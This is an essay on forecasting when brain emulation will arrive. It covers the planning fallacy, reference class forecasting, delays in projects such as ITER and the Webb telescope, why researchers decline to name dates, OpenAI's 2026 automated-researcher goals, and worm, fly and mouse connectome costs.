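Flyvbjerg distinguishes planners who believe their forecasts from those who deliberately understate cost or time to get approval. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl studied 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast, with no improvement over 70 years. They argued that honest errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink as people learned, so the best explanation was lying. The student experiments weaken that argument, because the students had nothing to gain and their errors still went mostly in one direction. In 2009 Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo treated delusion and deception as explanations that can both apply.

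The cost record is also disputed. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that much of what Flyvbjerg counts as underestimation comes from changes, made after an early budget, to what the project was meant to deliver. In their view, the forecasters may have priced the original plan quite well.

Projects can run late even when the forecasters are honest and unbiased. Suppose five teams each estimate the length of a job that will take ten years, and their estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of two years. The shortest of the five estimates will be about 7.7 years on average. A funder who always picks the team with the shortest estimate will see projects take about 30% longer than promised. A reader who hears mainly about the most exciting dates for brain emulation can be misled in the same way.

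Flyvbjerg's figures don't show whether managers "not directly involved" estimate well, because they compare forecasts with results without separating forecasters by how close they were to the work. But outside consultants and government officials usually review large public projects before approval, and most of those projects still overran, which suggests that distance alone isn't enough. An outsider probably also needs a record of similar projects and no stake in the answer. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay recommending the outside view, similarly advises asking an experienced outsider, and only about work that broadly resembles earlier projects.

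### Reference class forecasting step by step

Kahneman and Tversky had already described a five-step procedure for using such a record. A project that Kahneman recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) provides most of the numbers it needs. In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook about decision-making, and the members privately estimated that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert, who had also guessed about two years, realised that around 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

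1. Choose a reference class. Here it is teams that wrote a new curriculum from scratch.
2. Find the spread of results. About 40% failed, and those that finished took perhaps 8.5 years on average.
3. Make an estimate from the details of the case, which was two years.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict results, as a correlation between 0 and 1. Nobody measured this for textbooks, so suppose it is 0.3.
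5. Move the estimate towards the class average, using the formula: class average + correlation × (own estimate − class average).

The result is 8.5 + 0.3 × (2 − 8.5), or about 6.6 years, with a 40% chance of never finishing. The team finished after eight years. A correlation of 0 would have given 8.5 years, and may be the better choice here, because if every such team predicts two years, the prediction doesn't help distinguish one team from another.

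Kahneman and Tversky give a second formula for how much inside knowledge should narrow the range. The range for the single case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 makes the range only 5% narrower. They spelled this out because people usually make their ranges far too narrow. In the studies they cite, more than a quarter of the true values typically fell outside ranges that people were 98% sure contained them. Kahneman and Tversky also admitted that nobody had systematically tested their corrections.

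Flyvbjerg's version, which he calls reference class forecasting, skips the personal estimate of predictability and applies past overruns directly to the plan. In 2004 the consultants Ove Arup and Partners used it to check the budget for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had added 25% for surprises, making about £320 million. Based on 46 earlier rail projects, the base cost needed an extra 40% (£357 million in total) to have an even chance of being enough, and an extra 57% (£400 million) for an 80% chance. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. It combined parts of two planned routes, so it isn't a clean test, but its cost doesn't suggest that the higher figures were too cautious.

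*From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 for use alongside conventional forecasts and called it useful for "non-routine projects". The same steps work for time, using delays instead of extra costs. Percentages also let planners compare projects that have little else in common. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this for new products, because unrealistic planning may have similar causes even when the products differ.

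### Scientific projects without a precedent

The Human Genome Project is the most encouraging case for people who want to predict when a brain will be mapped, but whether it finished early depends on what counts as the human genome. It began in 1990 with a plan to sequence all human DNA in 15 years, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, two years early. The sequence they announced covered about 92% of the genome. The missing parts were mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. In 2022, 17 years after the planned finish, another group used machines that read much longer pieces of DNA to publish the first gapless human sequence, which still lacked the Y chromosome.

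ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has had a very different history. Its members signed the founding agreement in 2006.

| Schedule from | Start of operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

The last row somewhat overstates the delay, because the 2024 schedule starts operation with a more complete machine. But the date for running the machine on deuterium and tritium, the fuel it is meant to burn, also moved from 2027 in the 2010 schedule to 2035 and then to 2039, so that goal was 17 years away in 2010 and still 15 years away in 2024.

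The launch of the James Webb Space Telescope slipped in a similar way. In 1997 its planners hoped to launch in 2007 for half a billion dollars. The launch date was 2010 when NASA chose a main contractor in 2002, and 2018 after a new plan in 2011. That plan had more time in reserve and held for about six years, until problems late in assembly and testing used up the reserve. An independent review in 2018 listed "excessive optimism" among the causes, along with human error, inexperience and the complexity of the system. The telescope launched in December 2021, at a total cost of about $10 billion, and has worked very well.

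The difference probably has a lot to do with how the work was divided. The genome project repeated the same operation over and over in many laboratories, so a delay in one didn't stop the others, and a faster machine sped up all the remaining work. ITER and Webb each needed many different parts to fit together and work as one machine. ITER's parts come from several countries, and in 2022 its engineers found defects in large components that had already arrived. Flyvbjerg explains his cost figures in much the same way, noting that a solar farm is thousands of identical panels while a nuclear power station is closer to a single huge object.

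Apollo shows that a project can meet its target date without repeating earlier work. In 1961 President Kennedy set the target of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969 with a complicated machine that nobody had built before. But NASA's budget peaked at more than 4% of US federal spending. Three or four famous projects can't show how much factors such as repetition and funding each matter, and a project may be famous because of how early or late it finished.

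Tracing neurons looks more like reading DNA, while getting recordings, wiring and a model to work together as one brain looks more like building the Webb telescope. This is another reason to trust an emulation plan's date for mapping more than its final date. Schons's estimate for mapping a mouse connectome is about five years. It would take a little over four if the work kept to schedule as well as the genome project did up to 2003, about twelve if it slipped as much as Webb did after 2002, and about fourteen if it slipped as much as ITER has so far.

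That range is wide, but people can calculate one because they know what a connectome is and have finished smaller ones. All the projects described here had a known end product. The students knew what a thesis was, and the engineers at ITER and NASA could specify a machine and a test for whether it worked. Predicting a date for human brain emulation is closer to predicting one for an effective cure for leukaemia, which Kahneman and Tversky classed among "essentially unique" problems, where a forecaster has little or no record of similar cases.

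## What researchers say when asked for a date

A researcher who works on brain emulation might reasonably refuse to say when it will arrive, because there is so little record of similar cases to go on. Examples of such refusals are easy to find, but nobody has properly counted them. A count would need a list of the people in the field, one question for all of them, and a rule for classifying answers like "not in my lifetime". The available evidence is scattered interviews and public statements by people whom journalists and event organisers chose for their own reasons. The claim that researchers "often" decline therefore still needs testing, and interviews can test it only roughly.

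### Randal Koene's answers from 2011 to 2023

Koene has been organising work towards emulation since 1994. In a conversation described in Danaylov (2011), *Randal Koene*, he expected scientists to publish the field's basic literature during 2012. He also expected projects to begin on tools for measuring what neurons do inside a living brain, with early prototypes from the end of 2012 onward. He said only that emulation itself wouldn't take hundreds of years and that the time depended heavily on effort.

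Koene's predictions more or less came true. He published two papers on the foundations of emulation in 2012. By March 2014, when he spoke to MIRI, groups at Berkeley and MIT had prototypes of free-floating wireless sensors for the brain, and the Berkeley one was 126 micrometres in size. But these predictions were easy to get right, because he wrote the papers himself and set no deadline for the prototypes.

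His forecast in the MIRI interview was riskier. He predicted a fly-brain emulation around 2030 at the earliest, which he called "long-range guesswork". This depended on rapid progress in recording brain activity, which he thought likely because a strong group was working on the physics of recording. That progress probably didn't come, although he gave no measure for judging it. Foresight Institute's *Neurotech*, a summary of a later question-and-answer session with him, describes high-resolution recording as lagging while the mapping of connections moves extremely fast. Mapping finished ahead of his schedule. He had calculated that a project to both map and emulate the fly would finish in 2027 at the earliest, but the complete wiring map was ready by 2024.

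In May 2023 Koene spoke at a workshop in Oxfordshire on how to shorten the time to emulation. The summary of his talk in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) mentions measures of success, ways to stop errors from accumulating, and starting with simulated tissue, but does not give a year.

Other speakers at the workshop were bolder. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a scan of every synapse would take less than a year and cost under $100 million. Schons later estimated about the same cost for a mouse, which has less than a thousandth as many neurons. David Dalrymple of Oxford presented a plan built around ten years, which was how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive, so the figure was closer to a deadline than to an estimate of how long the work would take. The economist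 Robin Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin "in the next century".

### How many decline

The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collects the views of six brain researchers at MIT, none of whom gives a year for uploading a human brain. The institute asked them whether uploading is possible and desirable, and may never have asked when, so they didn't necessarily decline to give a date. Alan Jasanoff said that with current knowledge it was hard to imagine how anyone could do it, "but never say never". The article does give a time for mapping a mouse brain, another 10 to 15 years.

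The closest thing to a count of researchers' answers comes from *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), for which Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs and asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Five declined, despite his "best persuasive efforts", and sixteen answered anonymously. Only two gave a year under their own names: Kurzweil said 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and thought that machines would be about as smart as a mouse by 2029.

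Of Ford's 23 interviewees, 22% wouldn't name a year at all, and 91% wouldn't name one publicly. Whether researchers "often" refuse to name a year depends on which figure is used, and both are imprecise. Even if Ford had picked his interviewees at random, which he didn't, five refusals would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%. He also pressed people for an answer, and some who declined to name a year still gave him an interval.

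Of the 18 guesses, four fall between 2029 and 2040, seven between 2068 and 2098, and seven between 2118 and 2200. The median is 2093, decades later than in most of the larger surveys Ford knew of. Thirteen of the 18 are a whole number of decades after 2018, which suggests that people said something like "fifty years" or "a hundred years" and Ford did the addition. The five who declined to guess probably didn't have much better estimates.

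The Imagining the Digital Future Center produced another rough figure when it canvassed experts in late 2023. Of the 328 who answered at least one question, 97 (30%) skipped those about whether AI would reach human-like general intelligence by 2040. People skip questions because they are busy, bored or unsure, so 30% isn't a refusal rate. There isn't even a rough figure like this for brain emulation.

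### Reasons for declining

Koene didn't name a year because, he said, the time depends on effort, and effort depends largely on money. He had seen this in Spain, where he set up a neural engineering department to do long-term work, and its planning horizon shrank drastically when the financial crisis hit the country in 2009. But someone who is uncertain about funding can still estimate how long the work would take with a given amount of it. Koene also has an interest in saying that effort matters, since his foundation, Carboncopies, exists to bring emulation about and needs people to join in. He may still be right, at least about the parts of the work that money can speed up.

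Other researchers decline to give a date because they can see unsolved problems ahead. Many of Ford's interviewees told him that an unknown number of problems had to be solved to reach human-level AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described two of them. Machines couldn't yet read a textbook and reason with what they learned from it, and they couldn't plan over long periods by breaking large actions into small ones. He said that solving these problems had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so he couldn't predict when they would be solved.

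Russell wasn't against dates in general. In the same interview he said that we would be lucky to have good self-driving cars within five years. When pressed about human-level AI, he would say that he expected it in his children's lifetime. (Ford doesn't identify the five who declined, so Russell may have given him an anonymous year as well.)

Russell's remarks are enough for a crude forecast. He said the missing breakthroughs were similar in size to a dozen that AI researchers had made over the previous 60 years, which is one every five years. Suppose human-level AI needs two more, and they arrive at random at that rate. The median wait is then about eight years, with an 80% chance that it falls between three and nineteen. That is probably too early, since the next two breakthroughs might solve other problems, and Russell never claimed that his list was complete. A forecaster can allow for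 both doubts by making the range later and wider, and knowing which problems are unsolved helps in deciding by how much.

A wrong date can harm a researcher more than declining to give one, because people can quote it back to her for decades. Ford's results fit this explanation, since most people who gave a year did so anonymously. They may also have thought their guesses too rough to publish under their names, and anyone who said 2118 had little reason to fear being embarrassed in their lifetime. The risk of embarrassment is a reason for a researcher to stay quiet in public, but it doesn't show that her estimate is worthless, and an anonymous survey can remove that risk.

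Researchers may also want to protect their field from more hype. Davy Deng, one of the six at the McGovern Institute, says that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. He thinks hype and scepticism have both obscured real progress. Markram's promise of a human brain within ten years, which came before a very large European grant, is an obvious example of what cautious researchers want to avoid. But Deng's remark is one student's impression, and it is hard to say how much damage missed dates have done. Silence could even make the hype worse, because if everyone who thinks emulation is far off declines to say so, the public will mostly hear dates like McIntyre's.

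Finally, a date can turn into a commitment, though none of the researchers quoted here gave this as a reason. For example, a scientist might mention 2040 as a rough guess, and a funder might write it into a plan. If the work isn't finished by 2041, she may be considered late even though she never promised a date. Saying clearly whether a date is a forecast or a target should help, though other people may repeat the date without the label.

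### Pressure to name a date

Researchers who ask for funding usually have to estimate how long the work will take. At the 2023 workshop, teams pitched projects and the participants voted on which should receive small grants of $1,000 to $3,000. Two teams gave timelines for the part of the work they might soon have to deliver. One planned to compare methods of imaging brain tissue over four to six months, at a cost of $5,000 to $50,000. The other wanted to emulate very simple neural systems first and then more complex ones. It thought it might have a proof of concept within a year, for $550,000 to $1 million, but said only that more sophisticated systems would probably take longer.

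Companies can feel this pressure even more strongly. Stuart Russell told Martin Ford that the timeline for self-driving cars mattered economically because companies were investing so much, and that the major carmakers felt they would miss a major opportunity if they weren't early. A company that expects its rivals to move soon has a reason to announce its own date.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described these as internal goals and warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. The Information nevertheless called them a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

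On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached the intern goal. Its announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had mentioned the "few days" in March, so OpenAI didn't invent that criterion after the fact. But Heaven described an "autonomous" intern, while the September definition has people directing the work. Human interns also work under direction, so the difference may be only in wording, but it affects whether the company met its goal.

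OpenAI also did the measuring, using an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents, programs that write and run code with some independence, had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Among the successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half had needed a person to step in at least once. Those tasks were also much shorter than a few days. OpenAI acknowledged that its methods were preliminary and said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported the company's figures without any independent test.

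A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives estimated success rates for agents that worked without help.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after the deadline, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

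The improvement since March is large, but results from different months aren't strictly comparable, because researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models got better. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave this warning. It also reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, although one specialist said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

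OpenAI has a fair case that it met its target on time if "intern" means a useful assistant that needs supervision, but its published figures don't support the claim if the word means a system that can usually do several days of research alone. An outsider can't settle this, because OpenAI chose the definition, ran the measurements, and doesn't seem to have published a pass mark in advance. OpenAI also controlled much of the effort on which the date depended. By October its median researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. Koene has never had comparable control over the pace of brain emulation.

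The target for 2028 is vaguer. Fortune (2026) describes an automated researcher that would choose what to investigate and run the experiments itself, with less help and oversight from people, but "less" could mean almost anything. OpenAI could make the date much more informative by publishing before March 2028 which tasks the system must complete, how often it must succeed, and who outside the company will check.

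### Insiders who expected too long a wait

People inside a field sometimes err in the other direction and predict dates that are too late. In 1901, after a discouraging summer of glider trials, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903. Wilbur told this story in a 1908 speech and said he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since.

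Russell told Ford a similar story from nuclear physics to explain why he wouldn't predict a date for human-level AI. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. In Russell's telling, what Rutherford said would never happen took about 16 hours. But Szilard had only the idea. He didn't know of a material that would sustain a chain reaction, and the first reactor didn't run until December 1942. Rutherford was still badly wrong, but anyone planning for working reactors would have had nine years.

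Both stories are popular because they are surprising, so they can't show how common such mistakes are. People are less likely to retell the story of a physicist who correctly said in 1933 that some other idea would never work, or of an engineer who expected a machine in five years and got it in eight. The stories do show that even people at the front of a field can expect too long a wait. Wilbur Wright knew as much about flying machines as anyone alive, and he still overestimated the wait for one he was about to build himself.

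### What researchers can offer instead of a year

Wright responded to his mistake by giving up predictions, but if every expert did that, planners would have no expert forecasts to use. A foundation has to decide whether to pay for brain scanners now or wait for better ones, and a government has to decide whether to spend time this decade on laws about emulated people. If the experts give no date, these organisations will still act as if they had one, either by taking it from someone less careful or by assuming that emulation is too far off to matter.

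A researcher who doesn't want to name a year can give a range or a conditional forecast. To use invented numbers, she might say that human brain emulation has a 50% chance by 2060 if someone starts a billion-dollar programme by 2030, and a 10% chance if nobody does. She doesn't have to predict what funders will do. A planner who thinks such a programme has a 30% chance of starting by 2030 can calculate the overall chance as 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%.

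This meets most of the reasons for declining. The condition covers funding, and a wide range with a late upper end can allow for unsolved problems. No single outcome can prove the forecaster wrong, so she has less reason to fear for her reputation, and a 22% chance is hard to mistake for a promise or turn into hype. It doesn't help a researcher who believes any number would overstate what she knows, though she could still say something as loose as Russell's "in my children's lifetime". A journalist could also still print only the earliest year in the range.

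People can also often check a condition long before the predicted date. Koene's forecast for the fly depended on how fast recording improved between 2014 and 2019. Anyone who followed that work could have seen by 2019 that his reason for expecting an emulation around 2030 had weakened.

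## Dated promises for simulating and emulating brains

Koene's date for the fly came with a condition that people could check early, but Henry Markram's date, as most people heard it, did not. In July 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain in ten years. They had not built one by July 2019. The best-known model his team had published by then contained about 31,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat, or one for every 2.8 million neurons in a human brain.

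### The Human Brain Project

Markram's laboratory in Lausanne started Blue Brain in 2005, when IBM wanted to show off what was then the world's fastest supercomputer. Even Markram's critics admired his neuron models. In a book excerpt published in Scientific American, Seung credited him with measuring many types of cortical neuron in the laboratory and modelling each type as hundreds of linked electrical compartments.

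The team had a much weaker basis for the wiring, because nobody had mapped the connections in any piece of cortex. They followed Peters' rule, which assumes that wherever the branches of two neurons happen to touch, they form a synapse with some probability. Researchers had already found exceptions, and Seung expected many more. He seems to have been right. In 2025 a consortium that included Seung published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and found that neurons with similar responses connect more often than the closeness of their branches would predict.

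Markram also had no agreed way to show that he was succeeding. This became awkward later in 2009, when his rival at IBM, Dharmendra Modha, announced a simulation of a cat's brain. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that it was "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation" and sent copies to reporters. Modha's model neurons were less realistic than Markram's, but Seung thought the letter cast doubt on both projects, because anyone can run a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

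In early 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships" and announced about €1 billion for it over ten years. The publicity again promised a simulated human brain within a decade. The goal had also been ten years away in 2009, so the predicted date had slipped a year for each year that passed, much as the date for ITER's first operation has.

Many neuroscientists thought the attempt was premature. In July 2014 more than 150 of them sent the European Commission an open letter, which several hundred others later signed. They complained that the project was too narrow and badly run, and that its leaders had cut research on thought and behaviour from its core. They threatened to boycott it unless the Commission arranged an independent review. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015. The project replaced its three-man executive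 committee, which included Markram, with a larger board. In 2016 the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts became the project's scientific director. By then its main aim was to build shared tools and data for brain research.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had spent about €600 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the EU. It had produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, an online platform called EBRAINS where researchers share data and run models, and two large neuromorphic computers, which are designed to work somewhat like networks of neurons. It had also produced computer models of individual patients' brains, which doctors were testing in a French trial as a guide to epilepsy surgery.

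The project's defenders say it built tools that many laboratories now use, which is a reasonable defence of the spending but not of the forecast. The promise arguably never had a fair test, because the money came four years late, fell well short of a billion euros, and soon went to other aims. Blue Brain partly answers this objection, since Markram went on leading it with Swiss government money. It concentrated on the mouse, which has less than a thousandth as many neurons as a human, and closed at the end of 2024 without a detailed simulation of a whole mouse brain. The missing measurements probably mattered more than the politics. In 2009 nobody had a wiring map of even a cubic millimetre of cortex, and the ten-year plan depended on doing without one.

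### A worm with 300 neurons

Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project called Nemaload to study the worm's neurons with light, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if emulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. Nemaload ended in 2013, and the problem is still open. The lack of a wiring map can't explain why his prediction failed.

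OpenWorm, a community-run project, also began in 2011. It aims to simulate the entire animal, from the ion channels that carry electric current into a cell up to the crawling body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it can produce basic crawling. It can't yet reproduce the way a worm follows a smell, seeks out a comfortable temperature or learns. In the version they describe, the simulated neurons send signals to the body but receive none back from it.

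John White and his colleagues spent 15 years on the 1986 map and had to combine pieces of five different animals. The map showed the connections between neurons but, as Seung pointed out, not whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. A model must also include how each neuron responds to its inputs, which depends on its ion channels. Researchers have directly measured only a small subset of the worm's channels, so OpenWorm had to estimate many values from related channels in other species.

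Recordings of the worm's neurons at work could fill many of these gaps, but they are difficult to get. Schons reports that the best recordings cover about half of the neurons in worms that are held still and less than a third in worms that can move. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings of about 150 head neurons in moving worms, which would be about half, so the share depends on what counts as a usable recording. A crawling worm's head is only 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second. Its body also bends into loops and waves that no current software can follow. If researchers lose track of which bright dot is which neuron, they can't use the recording to set that neuron's parameters.

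Complete recordings of the neurons might still not be enough. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring map, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with. Years earlier, Seung had warned that if this kind of signalling proved critical to how brains work, a connectome might be the wrong starting point. For the worm, researchers seem instead to need a second map that covers this signalling. They have already matched 461 pairs of signalling molecules and the receptors that detect them.

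Worm modelling has made some progress. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm senses its surroundings and crawls in a realistic zigzag. In the same year, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead, though such networks simulate the worm rather than emulate it. In their best-scaling model, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 34 times as much data.

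Critics of brain emulation often ask how anyone could emulate a human when nobody has managed a worm. Seung gave a good answer in 2012, well before Dalrymple's deadline, so it isn't just an after-the-fact excuse. The worm's 300 neurons belong to about 100 types, so nearly every neuron (along with its twin on the other side of the body) needs its own model. Human brains have far fewer neuron types than neurons, and most of what is particular to a person may be in the wiring. Taking measurements from a neuron is also harder in a worm than in a mouse. The failure to emulate the worm therefore doesn't show that larger brains are impossible to emulate. But because the worm's wiring map was finished 40 years ago, the failure is strong evidence against dates calculated from the completion of a wiring map.

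### Eliasmith's fifty years

Chris Eliasmith's team at the University of Waterloo in Canada had built Spaun, a brain model that could do eight tasks, such as recognising digits, counting and drawing what it saw, but wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. In 2015 Eliasmith predicted in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* that machines would reach human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years, or around 2065. He meant artificial agents that can "move, react, adapt, and think much like human beings".

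He also published a table forecasting how many neurons ordinary computers and neuromorphic hardware would be able to simulate in real time in different periods, and what behaviour this would allow. The growth in neurons is based on an assumed doubling every eighteen months, or a factor of ten every five years. His hardware forecasts are the easiest to check.

| What Eliasmith expected | Due | What happened |
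|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic hardware runs millions of neurons in real time | 2018 or 2019 | Met. IBM had a chip with a million neurons in 2014 and soon linked several together. |
| Neuromorphic hardware runs billions of neurons in real time | 2018 or 2019 | Partly met. A machine at Manchester had a million processors by 2018 and a design limit of about a billion simple neurons, but a notable real-time brain model on it in 2019 had under 80,000. |
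| The number of neurons grows tenfold every five years | 2019 and 2024 | Ahead of schedule in capacity. A million neurons in 2014 implies 100 million in 2024, when Intel announced a system with room for more than a billion. |
| Human-level intelligence and physical ability | About 2065 | Not yet due. |

This is a respectable record, but capacity is the easiest thing to forecast, as with the hardware dates in the 2008 roadmap. A machine with room for a billion neurons is useful for emulation only if someone knows how to connect them. Eliasmith acknowledged this, calling his expectation that researchers would solve the difficult problems of algorithms and integration "perhaps the most fragile aspect" of his prediction. His growth rate also suggests that he allowed time for this work. Starting from a million neurons in 2014, tenfold growth every five years reaches the human brain's hundred billion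 in about 2039, which gives researchers 25 years to solve the other problems.

He was less successful in predicting where progress would come from. He expected it to come from brain-like methods, and thought critics of statistical machine learning were probably right that huge amounts of data wouldn't be enough. Since then, the largest gains in general ability have come from language models, which run on ordinary chips and learn from such data. Machines might reach human-level intelligence well before 2065 by methods he didn't expect. His date also covers physical ability, though, and he expected robots' motors and sense of touch to be a problem.

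The philosopher Daniela Hill, in *Future Games*, replied that suitable hardware, theories of the brain and large budgets may be necessary but not sufficient for building a mind. She agreed that the money would probably lead to better brain models, but added that "it is also possible that no real progress will be made". Eliasmith had been more confident, writing that the Human Brain Project and its American counterpart had enough funding "to ensure a good measure of success". Months later, the European project had to change its leaders and its aims.

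Hill also objected that Eliasmith never says what would count as a mind. He expected people to recognise one when they met it, much as they recognise a game without being able to define the word. Hill thought this made observers' impressions the test, and that those impressions could be mistaken. It also makes the 2065 date hard to check, because observers could disagree about the same machine. Eliasmith himself described his predictions as "broad (and likely wrong)".

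### The price of a mouse connectome

Forecasts for mapping a mouse brain are much easier to check, because it is fairly clear when a connectome is complete. The two estimates compared earlier, from the 2023 Wellcome report and from Schons, differ by a factor of about three in time and at least 20 in cost, and nearly all of the cost difference comes from a single task.

Tracing software sometimes cuts one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so a person has to proofread its work and fix the mistakes. According to Schons, this can take 40 hours or more for one mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million people working full time for a year. The Wellcome report put imaging at $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. It put proofreading at $7 billion to $21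 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Schons gives the present price as about $1,000 per neuron, so the report had already assumed that proofreading would become much cheaper.

Schons's lower estimate depends on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and better tracing software.

Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a polymer, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which then swells and stretches the tissue with it. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, and the finest parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller. If the tissue swells to twenty times its original width, details that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, so the microscope can separate them. Light microscopes can also show colour, which electron microscopes can't.

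Colour makes it possible to identify neurons by protein barcodes. The research organisation E11 Bio gets each neuron to make a random mixture of marker proteins, which coloured antibodies then reveal. Twenty such proteins, each either present or absent, would give about a million possible mixtures. A mouse has more neurons than that, but neighbouring neurons would rarely match, so software that lost track of a neuron at a damaged slice could use its colour to find it again on the other side.

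Google's PATHFINDER, the software part, has learned from thousands of neurons that people have already checked. It rejects a proposed join between two pieces if the result doesn't look like a real neuron. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

Dividing the Wellcome report's proofreading cost by 80 gives $88 million to $263 million. Adding the original imaging cost brings the total to roughly $290 million to $560 million, close to the higher of Schons's two figures, the low hundreds of millions. His headline figure of $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging, or proofreading that needs almost no people.

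Both of his figures are still projections. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this detail is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the barcodes as a proof of concept. A method that works on a small block can also run into new problems on a whole brain, where one torn slice may interrupt millions of neurons. An American programme that started in 2023 should give an early indication, since it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If it reaches the 2028 target with little human proofreading, Schons's estimate will look much more credible.

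Scaling up by a factor of a thousand, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment costs. Yet his optimistic budget for a complete human emulation, which also includes recording and modelling, is tens of billions. The two figures are consistent only if mapping becomes several times cheaper again by the 2040s. That could easily happen, given how far costs have already fallen, but the budget therefore depends on techniques that nobody has yet demonstrated.

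### Flies, fish and the human brain today

The Berkeley model of a fruit fly, published in 2024, is based on a wiring map. The researchers sent simulated sugar signals to the fly's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model calculated each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strength of each connection, and whether that connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the right neurons for feeding became active. So for some simple reflexes, the wiring and the sign of each connection seem to determine most of the response, though the model can do little else.

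The Fudan simulation of a human brain, from the same year, had 600,000 times as many neurons but much less biological detail. Its wiring was based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers' brains. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours on 14,000 graphics processors, mainly because the processors spent so long waiting for messages from one another. The team deserves credit for showing that a machine can simulate that many neurons.

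Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. They think emulation researchers should start with small animals, where they can measure nearly everything in one individual and find out which details matter. The larval zebrafish is probably the best candidate, because it is small and transparent, and researchers have recorded about 80% of its brain at once. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a single young fish while it behaved, then sliced and imaged the same brain. In early 2026 Schons expected its connectome within the year. Researchers could then fairly test a model built from that fish's wiring against its recorded activity.

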